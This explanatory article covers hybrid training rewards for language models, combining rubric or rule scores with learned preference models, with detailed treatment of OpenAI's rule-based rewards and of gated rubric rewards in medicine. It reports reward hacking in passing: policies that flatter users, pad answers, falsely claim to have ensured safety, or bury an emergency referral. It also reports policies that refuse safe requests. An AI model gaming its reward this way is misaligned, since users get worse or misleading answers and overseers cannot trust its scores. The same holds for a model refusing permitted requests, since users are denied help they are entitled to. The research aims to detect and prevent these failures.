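# Hybrid rewards: combining explicit criteria with learned preference models

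## What are the two kinds of reward, and why combine them?

A hybrid reward is a training signal for language models that scores each response on both explicit criteria, such as written rules or program checks, and overall quality, usually measured by a model trained on human preferences. Developers use hybrid rewards after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer a question, keep to a word limit or decline a dangerous request. Developers train those habits afterwards, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

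### How a reward trains a model

The language model being trained is called the policy. It samples one or more responses to a prompt from a dataset, and each complete response receives a single number, the reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters. In a video game or a robotics task, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that for language models the designers build the reward themselves, which gives them more control and more work.

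Training that only chased reward could pull the policy far from the capable model it started as, so the usual objective charges a price for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, and $r$ the reward, which is the only part of the objective that a hybrid reward changes. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

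Many systems also apply group normalization, best known from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy samples several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one ends up at about +1.73 and the rest at about −0.58. Lambert notes that when nearly all the responses to a prompt score alike, the division turns the few remaining differences into large training signals.

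### Learned preference models

A learned reward starts from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one (in some projects another language model does the picking). Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it to give the chosen response the higher number. The result is a reward model. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the first response wins:

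$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is largest when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

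The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A score of 3.2 therefore doesn't show by itself that a response is good, and it isn't on the same scale as "passed four checks out of five". Anyone who wants to add the two numbers has to account for this difference in scale first.

A reward model can pick up qualities nobody wrote down, such as a suitable tone or the right amount of detail, because comparisons convey priorities that people find hard to state. Wu (2025) adds in *Sailing by the Stars* that a trained reward model can serve many tasks, while hand-written rules usually fit only one, although the preference data it needs is expensive.

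The weakness of a learned preference model is that its standards are hidden. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Constitutions to Control* that preference training reduces many considerations to one overall judgment. Developers cannot easily tell which consideration drives a score, and they generally have to collect new comparisons to change the priorities.

Reward models also learn annotators' habits. People tend to favor answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn to do the same, which is known as sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that long responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in comparison datasets, so reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases even in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference for the writing style of particular model families.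 When Gaebler and colleagues fitted ordinary reward models to comparisons with a deliberate gender bias, the models largely reproduced that bias.

### Explicit criteria

Explicit criteria state what a response must or must not do. They are often written as a rubric, a list that a grader checks item by item. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some items are hard rules that require the response to name exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as clear organization and engaging language.

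To turn a rubric into a number, the usual method is a weighted average. If $v_i$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's positive weight, the rule score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), this is the share of criteria met. For rubrics that also list behavior to avoid, the formula needs a term that penalizes the behavior or gives credit for its absence.

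For some criteria, a program called a verifier can compute the value $v_i$ by counting words, comparing a final answer with the known one, or running code against tests. A verifier is exact, but it needs something definite to check. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many domains have no accessible answer or specification.

No program can check whether a paragraph explains an artifact's mysterious origins, so developers have a general language model read the response and mark each such criterion as met or not met. This grader makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the vote on about 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 83%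 in medicine and 76% in science. During training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share (by weight) of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A third option is a trained classifier. Developers label responses 1 or 0 on some property, such as whether the final answer is correct, and fit a model that predicts the label. Its output estimates the probability that a response has the property, so it has an absolute meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) allow any of these kinds of evaluator to apply a rubric, so readers can't infer much about a score's reliability from the phrase "rule-based".

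Developers can read and edit explicit criteria, whereas a conventional reward model has no separate weight for each criterion that they could find and correct. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, and used 89 of them in a reward with weights fitted to AI feedback. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. The researchers changed this reward to a penalty, and the models they then trained responded much less to users' stated opinions.

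Explicit criteria do not cover everything that makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical prompts with the more accurate grader, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

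One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer, or a format. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. The evidence is correlational and relies on models as judges and one training run per configuration, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, though the direction was the same in all four main runs.

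### Reward hacking, and why each reward might check the other

Those medical answers are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This requires no intent, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even when the scoring is flawed. Lambert connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a typical training run, the reward keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses peaks and then declines.

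A policy can hack the two kinds of reward in different ways. It can raise its score from a reward model by flattering the user or sounding confident, and its score on a rubric by mentioning every listed topic or, in an example from Shan and Shao, by declaring that it has ensured safety without doing so. The main argument for combining the rewards is that each can catch hacks the other misses, which leaves the policy fewer easy ways to gain. For example, a verifier fails a confident wrong answer that a reward model might score highly, and a judgment of overall quality can mark down a bloated answer that satisfies every item on a rubric.

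*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for combining the two. It used the same language model to score responses with different rewards on RewardBench v2, a benchmark of how well a reward identifies the better response. A rubric alone scored 77.0 and an overall quality score alone 80.0. Combining them scored 84.7, and adding program checks raised this to 85.1. Evidently, at least some of the two signals' errors fall on different responses. But the benchmark's responses are fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps moving toward whatever errors remain in the reward.

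The argument also fails wherever the two rewards share a flaw, and a bias toward length appears to be one. *Reward Bias Substitution* observes that responses grow longer under rubric rewards, just as they do under learned ones. If annotators favored long answers and the rubric mostly rewards inclusion, both rewards push toward longer responses. Liu and colleagues similarly say that combining several reward models makes over-optimization harder but doesn't eliminate it.

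### Adding, limiting and conditioning

Developers combine the two signals in three main ways.

| Design | How the final reward arises | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | A weighted sum of the rule score and the overall-quality score | A high score on one side can make up for a low one on the other |
| Limiting | A gate: one score decides whether, or in what range, the other counts | A response that fails the gate cannot fully recover through its other merits |
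| Conditioning | A reward model reads the criteria along with the response and gives one score | There is no weight to set between two scores, but the trade-off disappears inside the model |

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A polished but wrong answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0 from the verifier, while a clumsy but correct one gets 0.3 for quality and 1 from the verifier. In a plain sum, the correct answer wins, 1.3 to 0.9. If quality counts three times as much, the wrong answer wins, 2.7 to 1.9. With a gate that gives every wrong answer a total reward of zero, the correct answer wins whatever the weight. Sums have the same weakness inside rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

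In a well-known example, OpenAI's rule-based rewards add a rule score for safe behavior to a reward model's score. Reward models that take the criteria as input are called rubric-conditioned.

### What counts as a hybrid

In all these designs, both signals apply to the same response. Many other systems that use both kinds of reward send different prompts to different rewards, which is more accurately called routing. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, defines a "hybrid" reward that equals the rule score when a response is verifiable and the reward model's score when it is open-ended. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, likewise used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general prompts. Routing widens the range of tasks a policy can train on, but it does not let one reward check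 the other, because math solutions go only to the verifier and essays only to the preference model.

Researchers also use the word "hybrid" for other kinds of reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies it to a rubric score plus a bonus for a perfect result, without a preference model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses it for a weighted sum that trains a model to write rubrics, not to answer questions. Liu and colleagues use it for rewards that score both the intermediate steps of a solution and its outcome.

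The overall-quality part of a true hybrid differs from paper to paper. It may be a reward model trained on comparisons, an LLM judge (a general language model instructed, but not specifically trained, to grade responses), as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, or a likelihood (the probability that a language model assigns to a text). These signals have different faults. A reward model reproduces the habits of its annotators. Several studies that Lambert cites found that LLM judges tend to favor their own writing. A likelihood measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is. A gain from pairing rules with an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that the same rules would help a trained reward model.

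## How does adding a rule score to a reward model work?

The simplest hybrid reward adds the rule score to the reward model's score. OpenAI developed a reward of this kind to teach its models when and how to refuse dangerous requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) explained the method, tested its parts, and set the pattern for additive combinations. Its central idea is to fit each rule's weight so that the total reward ranks sample responses in the order the rules require.

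OpenAI had used an earlier version of this method for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a GPT-4 classifier that used a multiple-choice rubric to assign each response a category, such as a refusal in the desired style or a response with disallowed content. On some safety-related prompts, that category determined an extra reward. OpenAI also rewrote preference data that conflicted with the rules and calculated weights to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences. Mu and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice question with many small yes-or-no questions and explained the calculation.

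### Why the reward model needed rules

The starting point was a "helpful-only" reward model. Annotators had ranked its training responses by helpfulness alone, and none of the prompts asked for unsafe content, so the model had little basis for judging refusals. When a request called for a refusal, the model's scores did not separate a good refusal from a clumsy one, or either from a response with forbidden content.

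The standard remedy is to collect human comparisons about safety and train the reward model on those as well. Mu and colleagues ran into two problems with it. One was that annotators filled gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, some favored responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

The mix of examples caused a worse failure. The researchers' first policy trained with human safety data refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had rated several responses to each safe prompt, but only a third of those sets included a refusal marked as bad, and good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. This imbalance caused the failure even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers then added bad refusals to the comparisons by hand and used the corrected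 reward model as their human-data baseline.

A rule score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which examples the reward model was trained on. Whenever the policy refuses a safe request during training, the rule score lowers the reward for that response.

### From a written policy to probabilities

OpenAI's example policy assigns each request one of three response types. A hard refusal, for requests for things like criminal advice, should be a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, should also acknowledge how the user feels and encourage them to seek help. All other requests, including safe ones that sound dangerous, should get a full answer.

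For each type, Mu and colleagues wrote short true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". There are 21 statements in all. A language model reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes one input to the rule score. They chose narrow statements because language models classify them more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

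The rule score also uses five broader categories: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. To estimate the probability that a response belongs to each category, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the relevant statements and rescaled the five results to sum to 1. They used human labels only at this stage, labeling 518 responses to improve the grader's prompts. After that, their largest grader was right about 94% of the time on average.

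### The sum

The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, and $w_i$ is the weight on that probability. A positive weight makes the statement or category a bonus, and a negative weight makes it a penalty. $N$ is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

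On a safe request, the rule score penalizes refusals, which a grader can detect easily, while the reward model still ranks responses that answer the request. If the grader assigns two responses the same probabilities, only the reward model's score separates them.

Unlike the weighted average in the previous section, this rule score has no fixed range. Each rule's weight has to be set in the reward model's units, which are arbitrary, so nobody can tell from a written policy whether a judgmental tone should lower the reward by 0.5 or 5.

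### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

Mu and colleagues used ranked examples to answer this question. For each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, they had a helpful-only language model write four responses of different quality, since a model with safety training might refuse to write the worst one. When the request called for a hard refusal, the set could contain one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic checks then confirmed that each response had the intended traits. The rules determine the ranking, so no human has to compare the responses.

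The researchers chose the weights that minimize a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $y_a$ is the response that should rank higher, and $y_b$ is the one that should rank lower. A pair adds nothing to the loss if $y_a$ scores at least 1 point higher than $y_b$. Otherwise, it adds the amount by which the lead falls short of 1.

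Take an invented example with a request the model should refuse. The reward model gives an ideal refusal 1.0, a judgmental refusal 1.4 and a forbidden answer 2.5, which is exactly the wrong order. Fitting starts with every weight at zero, so the totals equal the reward model's scores, and the three pairs have these losses:

- ideal against judgmental: 1 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 1.4
- ideal against forbidden: 1 + 2.5 − 1.0 = 2.5
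- judgmental against forbidden: 1 + 2.5 − 1.4 = 2.1

The mean loss is 2.0. Suppose the grader recognizes each response with certainty, and only the weights on "ideal" and "forbidden" can change. A bonus of 1.4 for "ideal" and a penalty of 2.1 for "forbidden" then put the responses in the right order.

| Response | Reward model | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1.0 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
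| Judgmental refusal | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Forbidden answer | 2.5 | −2.1 | 0.4 |

Each response now scores exactly 1 point above the next, and the loss is zero. These are the smallest weights that achieve this. With a bonus below 1.4, the ideal refusal would lead the judgmental one by less than 1 point, and with a penalty below 2.1, the judgmental refusal would lead the forbidden answer by less than 1 point.

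The hinge loss gives no reason to raise the weights further. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing them up even after every pair was in order, because it shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Mu and colleagues also applied weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, at the strongest setting that did not add ranking errors on test data. OpenAI explains in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that the rules should enforce the safety ranking without changing the total more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide matters such as writing style.

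Fitting the weights also adjusts for an uncertain grader. Suppose the grader gives the ideal refusal a 0.9 probability of being ideal and the judgmental refusal 0.2. A bonus of 1.4 would raise the ideal refusal's score relative to the judgmental one by only 0.98, leaving it ahead by 0.58. The bonus would have to rise to 2.0 to restore a lead of 1. Fitting therefore assigns larger weights when the grader is less discriminating, which also magnifies the grader's mistakes.

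All prompts of a type share the same weights, but the reward model's errors vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on a second request the reward model gives the ideal refusal 0.5 and an especially fluent forbidden answer 4.5. With the weights from the table, the totals are 1.9 and 2.4, so the forbidden answer scores higher. Fitting on both prompts would raise the weights, but no finite weights can offset every score the reward model could give. Training adds to this risk because it pushes the policy toward responses with high totals, some of which may be unlike anything in the fitting data.

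The fit involves about twenty numbers per response type and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues used all their training prompts but found that about 300 per category were enough to keep ranking errors low. Because the loss includes the reward model's scores, a developer who replaces the reward model has to fit the weights again. A later section compares other ways to choose the balance, from setting it by hand to adjusting it during training.

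### Checking the reward before training

Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive, and a flaw in the reward often shows up only at the end, as it did with the policy that refused everything. To check the reward earlier, the researchers set aside some of the ranked examples, computed the total reward for each response, and counted how often a flawed response scored above the ideal one.

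In the example above, the ideal refusal loses both of its comparisons when the weights are zero, an error rate of 100%, and wins both with the fitted weights, which brings the rate down to 0%. If the error rate stays high after fitting, the developer can add statements, rewrite the grader's prompts or replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula before starting training.

With the largest grader, flawed responses outranked the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5%, 23% and 33%. The smallest grader did surprisingly well on hard refusals, given that it classified only 44% of the statements correctly on average, possibly because the sum uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A grader that answers "yes" too readily can still help if it assigns "yes"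 a higher probability when the statement is true.

A low error rate is necessary but doesn't guarantee a good reward. The check doesn't compare flawed responses with each other, so a reward can pass without error if it ranks the ideal refusal first and the forbidden answer second, ahead of a merely judgmental refusal. The test responses are also easier to grade than those a policy will produce. Mu and colleagues used the rule classifiers, among other filters, to confirm that the synthetic responses had the right traits, so responses they misclassified were less likely to enter the data.

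### What training with the sum achieved

The main experiment compared three policies, each about the size of GPT-4 but trained on a much narrower data mix. The first trained on the helpful-only reward model, with no safety data. The second used human safety comparisons in its reward model and human-approved responses as demonstrations. The third used the sum of the helpful-only reward model and the rule score, with the ideal synthetic responses as demonstrations. All three trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

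Mu and colleagues measured how often a policy avoided forbidden content, $S$, and how often it answered safe requests without refusing, $U$. They combined the two in an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a policy can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which policy produced them.

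| Policy trained with | Avoided forbidden content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpful-only reward model plus rule score | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The hybrid scored clearly higher on F1 than the human-data policy. The human-data policy refused one safe prompt about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the hybrid answered that success depends on factors such as the runner's skill.

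The hybrid's F1 score was 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only policy's. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But F1 probably understates the rules' effect, because Mu and colleagues define the safety rate as a share of all responses, including those to safe prompts, which seldom lead to forbidden content. The reported standard errors are consistent with this definition, since they fit a sample of roughly 350 responses, close to the total number of prompts in the human evaluation.

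The difference is much larger in a test on unsafe requests alone. The researchers took 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled five responses to each. The helpful-only policy avoided forbidden content in 69% of responses, the hybrid in 96%, and the human-data policy in 99.8%. On 198 safe requests from XSTest, a public benchmark of harmless questions that sound alarming, the helpful-only policy and the hybrid each answered 99.5%, while the human-data policy answered 95.5%.

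The rules did not visibly harm general ability. On four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, the hybrid scored within 1.5 points of the helpful-only policy, close to the margin of error. Most of the questions have short, checkable answers, so these benchmarks would not reveal a decline in the quality of longer writing.

### What each part contributed

The researchers took the hybrid apart using a smaller policy, which needed about 0.5% of the large one's training compute. They kept the large reward model and the large grader. An automatic evaluation gave these results, where "refusal style" is the share of hard refusals with no faults:

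| Smaller policy trained with | Avoided forbidden content | Answered safe requests | Refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% | 89.9 |
| Reward model only, plus synthetic demonstrations | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% | 92.3 |
| Rules only on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 92.7 |
| Both rewards, no synthetic demonstrations | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 92.2 |
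| Both rewards | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |

The appendix that lists these numbers appears to have two column headings swapped. As printed, the human-data policy would be the least safe and the most willing to answer, which contradicts the text and every other test. The table above swaps the headings back. This doesn't change the F1 scores, because the formula treats the two rates alike.

The hybrid scored 4.2 points higher than the reward model alone, but the rule score accounts for only part of that gain. The hybrid also started from a policy trained to imitate the ideal synthetic responses, and its training included safety prompts that the reward-model-only policy's did not. A policy with the same demonstrations and prompts but no rule score reached 92.3. Adding the rule score raised this by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. It made the policy safer by 5.3 points but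 slightly less willing to answer safe requests. It had a far larger effect on refusal style, raising the share of refusals with a good style from 0% to 77%. Demonstrations alone did not preserve that style once the policy was trained with a reward model that did not reward it.

It is harder to tell what the reward model adds on safety prompts. Using rules alone on those prompts lowered F1 by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and most of the loss came from extra refusals. The reward model still scored every other prompt, so the policy never trained without it. More importantly, an F1 score for safety and refusals doesn't measure whether the answers were well written or complete, which the reward model is meant to ensure. The experiment shows that rules and a reward model can be used together, but gives little evidence of how much quality the reward model preserved.

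The strongest evidence for adding rules comes from reward models that were already overcautious. A smaller policy trained with the human-data reward model answered only 75% of safe requests. Adding only the rule score raised this to 92% and increased F1 from 85.7 to 93.9, but safety fell by about 3 points and refusal style fell from 94% to 84%. In a second test, adding the rules to a reward model with outdated safety data raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2 and refusal style from 0% to 75%. The text reports 10% fewer needless refusals in this case, which matches the printed column headings, but it is unclear which rate improved most. Both rates rose, and the gains in F1 were several times the margin of error.

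Hand-set weights came close to fitted ones on F1. The researchers gave the five categories weights of 1, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓ and −1, from ideal down to disallowed, and also tried ten times those values. F1 was 93.1 with the small weights, 92.9 with the large ones and 94.1 with fitted weights, so the advantage of fitting could be chance. But only 3% of hard refusals had the ideal style with the small weights, compared with 68% with the large ones. The policy trained with the large weights avoided forbidden content 98.6% of the time but answered only 87.7% of safe requests.

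The earlier example shows how this can happen. A judgmental refusal counts as unacceptable, so with the small weights it totals about 1.1, compared with 2.0 for the ideal refusal and 1.5 for the forbidden answer. The ideal refusal's lead is so small that a reward model that scored some other kind of refusal slightly higher would put that one first. With the large weights, the ideal refusal totals 11.0, the judgmental one −1.9 and the forbidden answer −7.5. The rules now create such large gaps that the reward model's differences of a point or two hardly matter.

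Mu and colleagues also tested graders of different sizes. Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about constant. Refusal style was good with the smallest graders, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. They suggest that a weak grader mostly encourages refusing, which the policy learns to do well, and that only a strong grader can encourage both answering and good style.

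A developer can change a policy's behavior by adjusting the mix of training prompts as well as the weights. More safety prompts made the policy safer but slightly more prone to refuse. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones traded unsafe answers against unnecessary refusals. Soft refusals had poor style at first because the prompts calling for them were only about a quarter as common as safe ones. Making the two kinds of prompt equally common improved the style without harming the other measures.

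The method also needs less human data. When the researchers cut the human safety data to the same 518 responses that the rules required, the smaller policy's F1 fell to 81.5. Different people labeled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

### How far the results can be trusted

The automatic evaluation uses the same statements and the same kind of grader that supplied the rule score during training. If the grader misclassifies some forbidden answers as safe, the policy can learn to produce such answers, and the evaluation will also count them as safe. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They used new prompts, converted the probabilities to yes-or-no labels and left out the fitted weights, but none of these steps removes errors that the grader makes in both training and evaluation.

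Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 95% of the hybrid's responses to the WildChat prompts as free of forbidden content, compared with 86% for the helpful-only policy and 99% for the human-data policy. This supports the ranking from OpenAI's own grader, although the hybrid's gain over the helpful-only policy is about 10 points instead of 27.

The human evaluation avoids the shared grader but is small. It had 283 prompts that the model should answer and only 70 that called for a hard refusal, so a handful of responses can noticeably change the safety rate. The evaluators were also members of the research team. Their knowledge of the content policy helps accuracy, but they judged by the same understanding of it that shaped the rules. The scores come from checkpoints late in training, so the standard errors do not measure how much the results would differ if training were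 repeated.

Whether the hybrid is better than human data depends on how serious a needless refusal is compared with a forbidden answer. F1 gives them equal weight. Judging by the human evaluation for safe requests and WildChat for unsafe ones, the hybrid would refuse about 120 fewer of every 1,000 safe requests and give forbidden content on about 40 more of every 1,000 unsafe ones. That trade is attractive for mildly rude text but poor for instructions that could help someone kill. A developer could use larger weights for the dangerous categories, though this would lead to more refusals.

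More careful data collection might also have made the human-data baseline's policy less cautious. The researchers had already found that its comparisons contained too few bad refusals, and repaired them by drawing on about 50 refusals from a list. Mu and colleagues would reply that such data is hard to get right and that this is part of their argument, since correcting a rule takes much less time than collecting comparisons again.

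The rule score can also be wrong because the prompt was assigned the wrong response type. An automatic system labeled each training prompt, and humans disagreed with 15% of its "answer this" labels and 10% of its "hard refusal" labels. On a mislabeled prompt, the rule score rewards the wrong behavior even if the grader is accurate and the weights fit well. The human-data policy used human labels, so this error affected only the hybrid. That makes the hybrid's results more impressive, but a deployed system could fail in the same way.

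The biggest open question is whether the method works for tasks other than safety. A grader can check a refusal for recognizable parts, such as an apology and a statement of inability. Mu and colleagues doubt that the method extends easily to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where the rules are harder to state. Their accuracy figures support this doubt. The largest grader was 99.6% accurate at identifying threatening language, but only 83% accurate at judging whether a response was complete and accurate, the statement closest to a judgment of overall quality. They suggest leaving such judgments to the reward model and using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, but they did not test this split outside safety.

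### Use in OpenAI's models

OpenAI reports that it has used rule-based rewards in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to keep using them in later models. The first version was the multiple-choice one. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI says that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive requests 29% more often. The two models also differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much the rules contributed. The 2024 experiments isolate the effect of the rules better, but they use a simplified policy with only four topics (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and OpenAI's real policies cover more.

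The repository *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the human-labeled responses, the fitting code and sample synthetic data with reward model scores. Outsiders can use these to repeat the fit, but Mu and colleagues did not release the code that trained the policies. They estimate that applying the whole method to an open model with 8 billion parameters would take at most five days on 16 GPUs, so an independent test is feasible.

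OpenAI has since tried a different way of combining the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that safety training for GPT-5 multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a response that scores zero for safety gets zero reward, no matter how helpful it is.

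## When should rules limit the reward instead of adding to it?

When rule and quality scores are added together, a high enough quality score can make up for a broken rule, as it did for the fluent forbidden answer in the previous section. If developers want a rule to hold no matter how good the rest of the response is, they need the rule to limit how much reward a response can get for quality.

Suppose a user asks about something that could be dangerous, and the policy writes three responses. Response A gives full details, B gives general guidance, and C refuses. Each gets helpfulness and safety scores between 0 and 1. The gate in the last column sets the reward to the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.6, and to 0 otherwise.

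| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full details | 0.95 | 0.4 | **1.35** | 0.38 | 0 |
| B: general guidance | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | **0.42** | **0.6** |
| C: refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

A wins under the sum, while B wins under the product and the gate.

A heavier weight on safety would also make B win here, but only within a narrow range. If safety counts $w$ times as much as helpfulness, B beats A once $w$ exceeds 1.17, and C beats B once $w$ exceeds 1.67. If B's helpfulness were 0.5, no weight would work, because B would need a weight above 1.5 to beat A and below 1.33 to beat C. B would still win under the gate, but it would lose to A under the product, 0.35 to 0.38, because a product still lets one score partly make up for the other.

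### How minor points can offset a critical omission

The same thing happens among the items of a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 clinical study, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with a weighted sum of rubric items as the reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response makes an emergency referral clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

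The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original model. In one response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The policy wrote more than 10,000 characters in reply to the message "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A response could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping its key recommendation and naming one more relevant item.

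The proposed remedy is to divide the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. Take a group of three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and suppose the policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time, independently. In a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If the group earns 3 points only when all three hold, the gains are very different:

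- improving an easy criterion adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054
- improving the hard criterion adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243

The hard criterion is now worth 4.5 times as much as an easy one. The study compared this remedy with several others:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria counted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
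| Original criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
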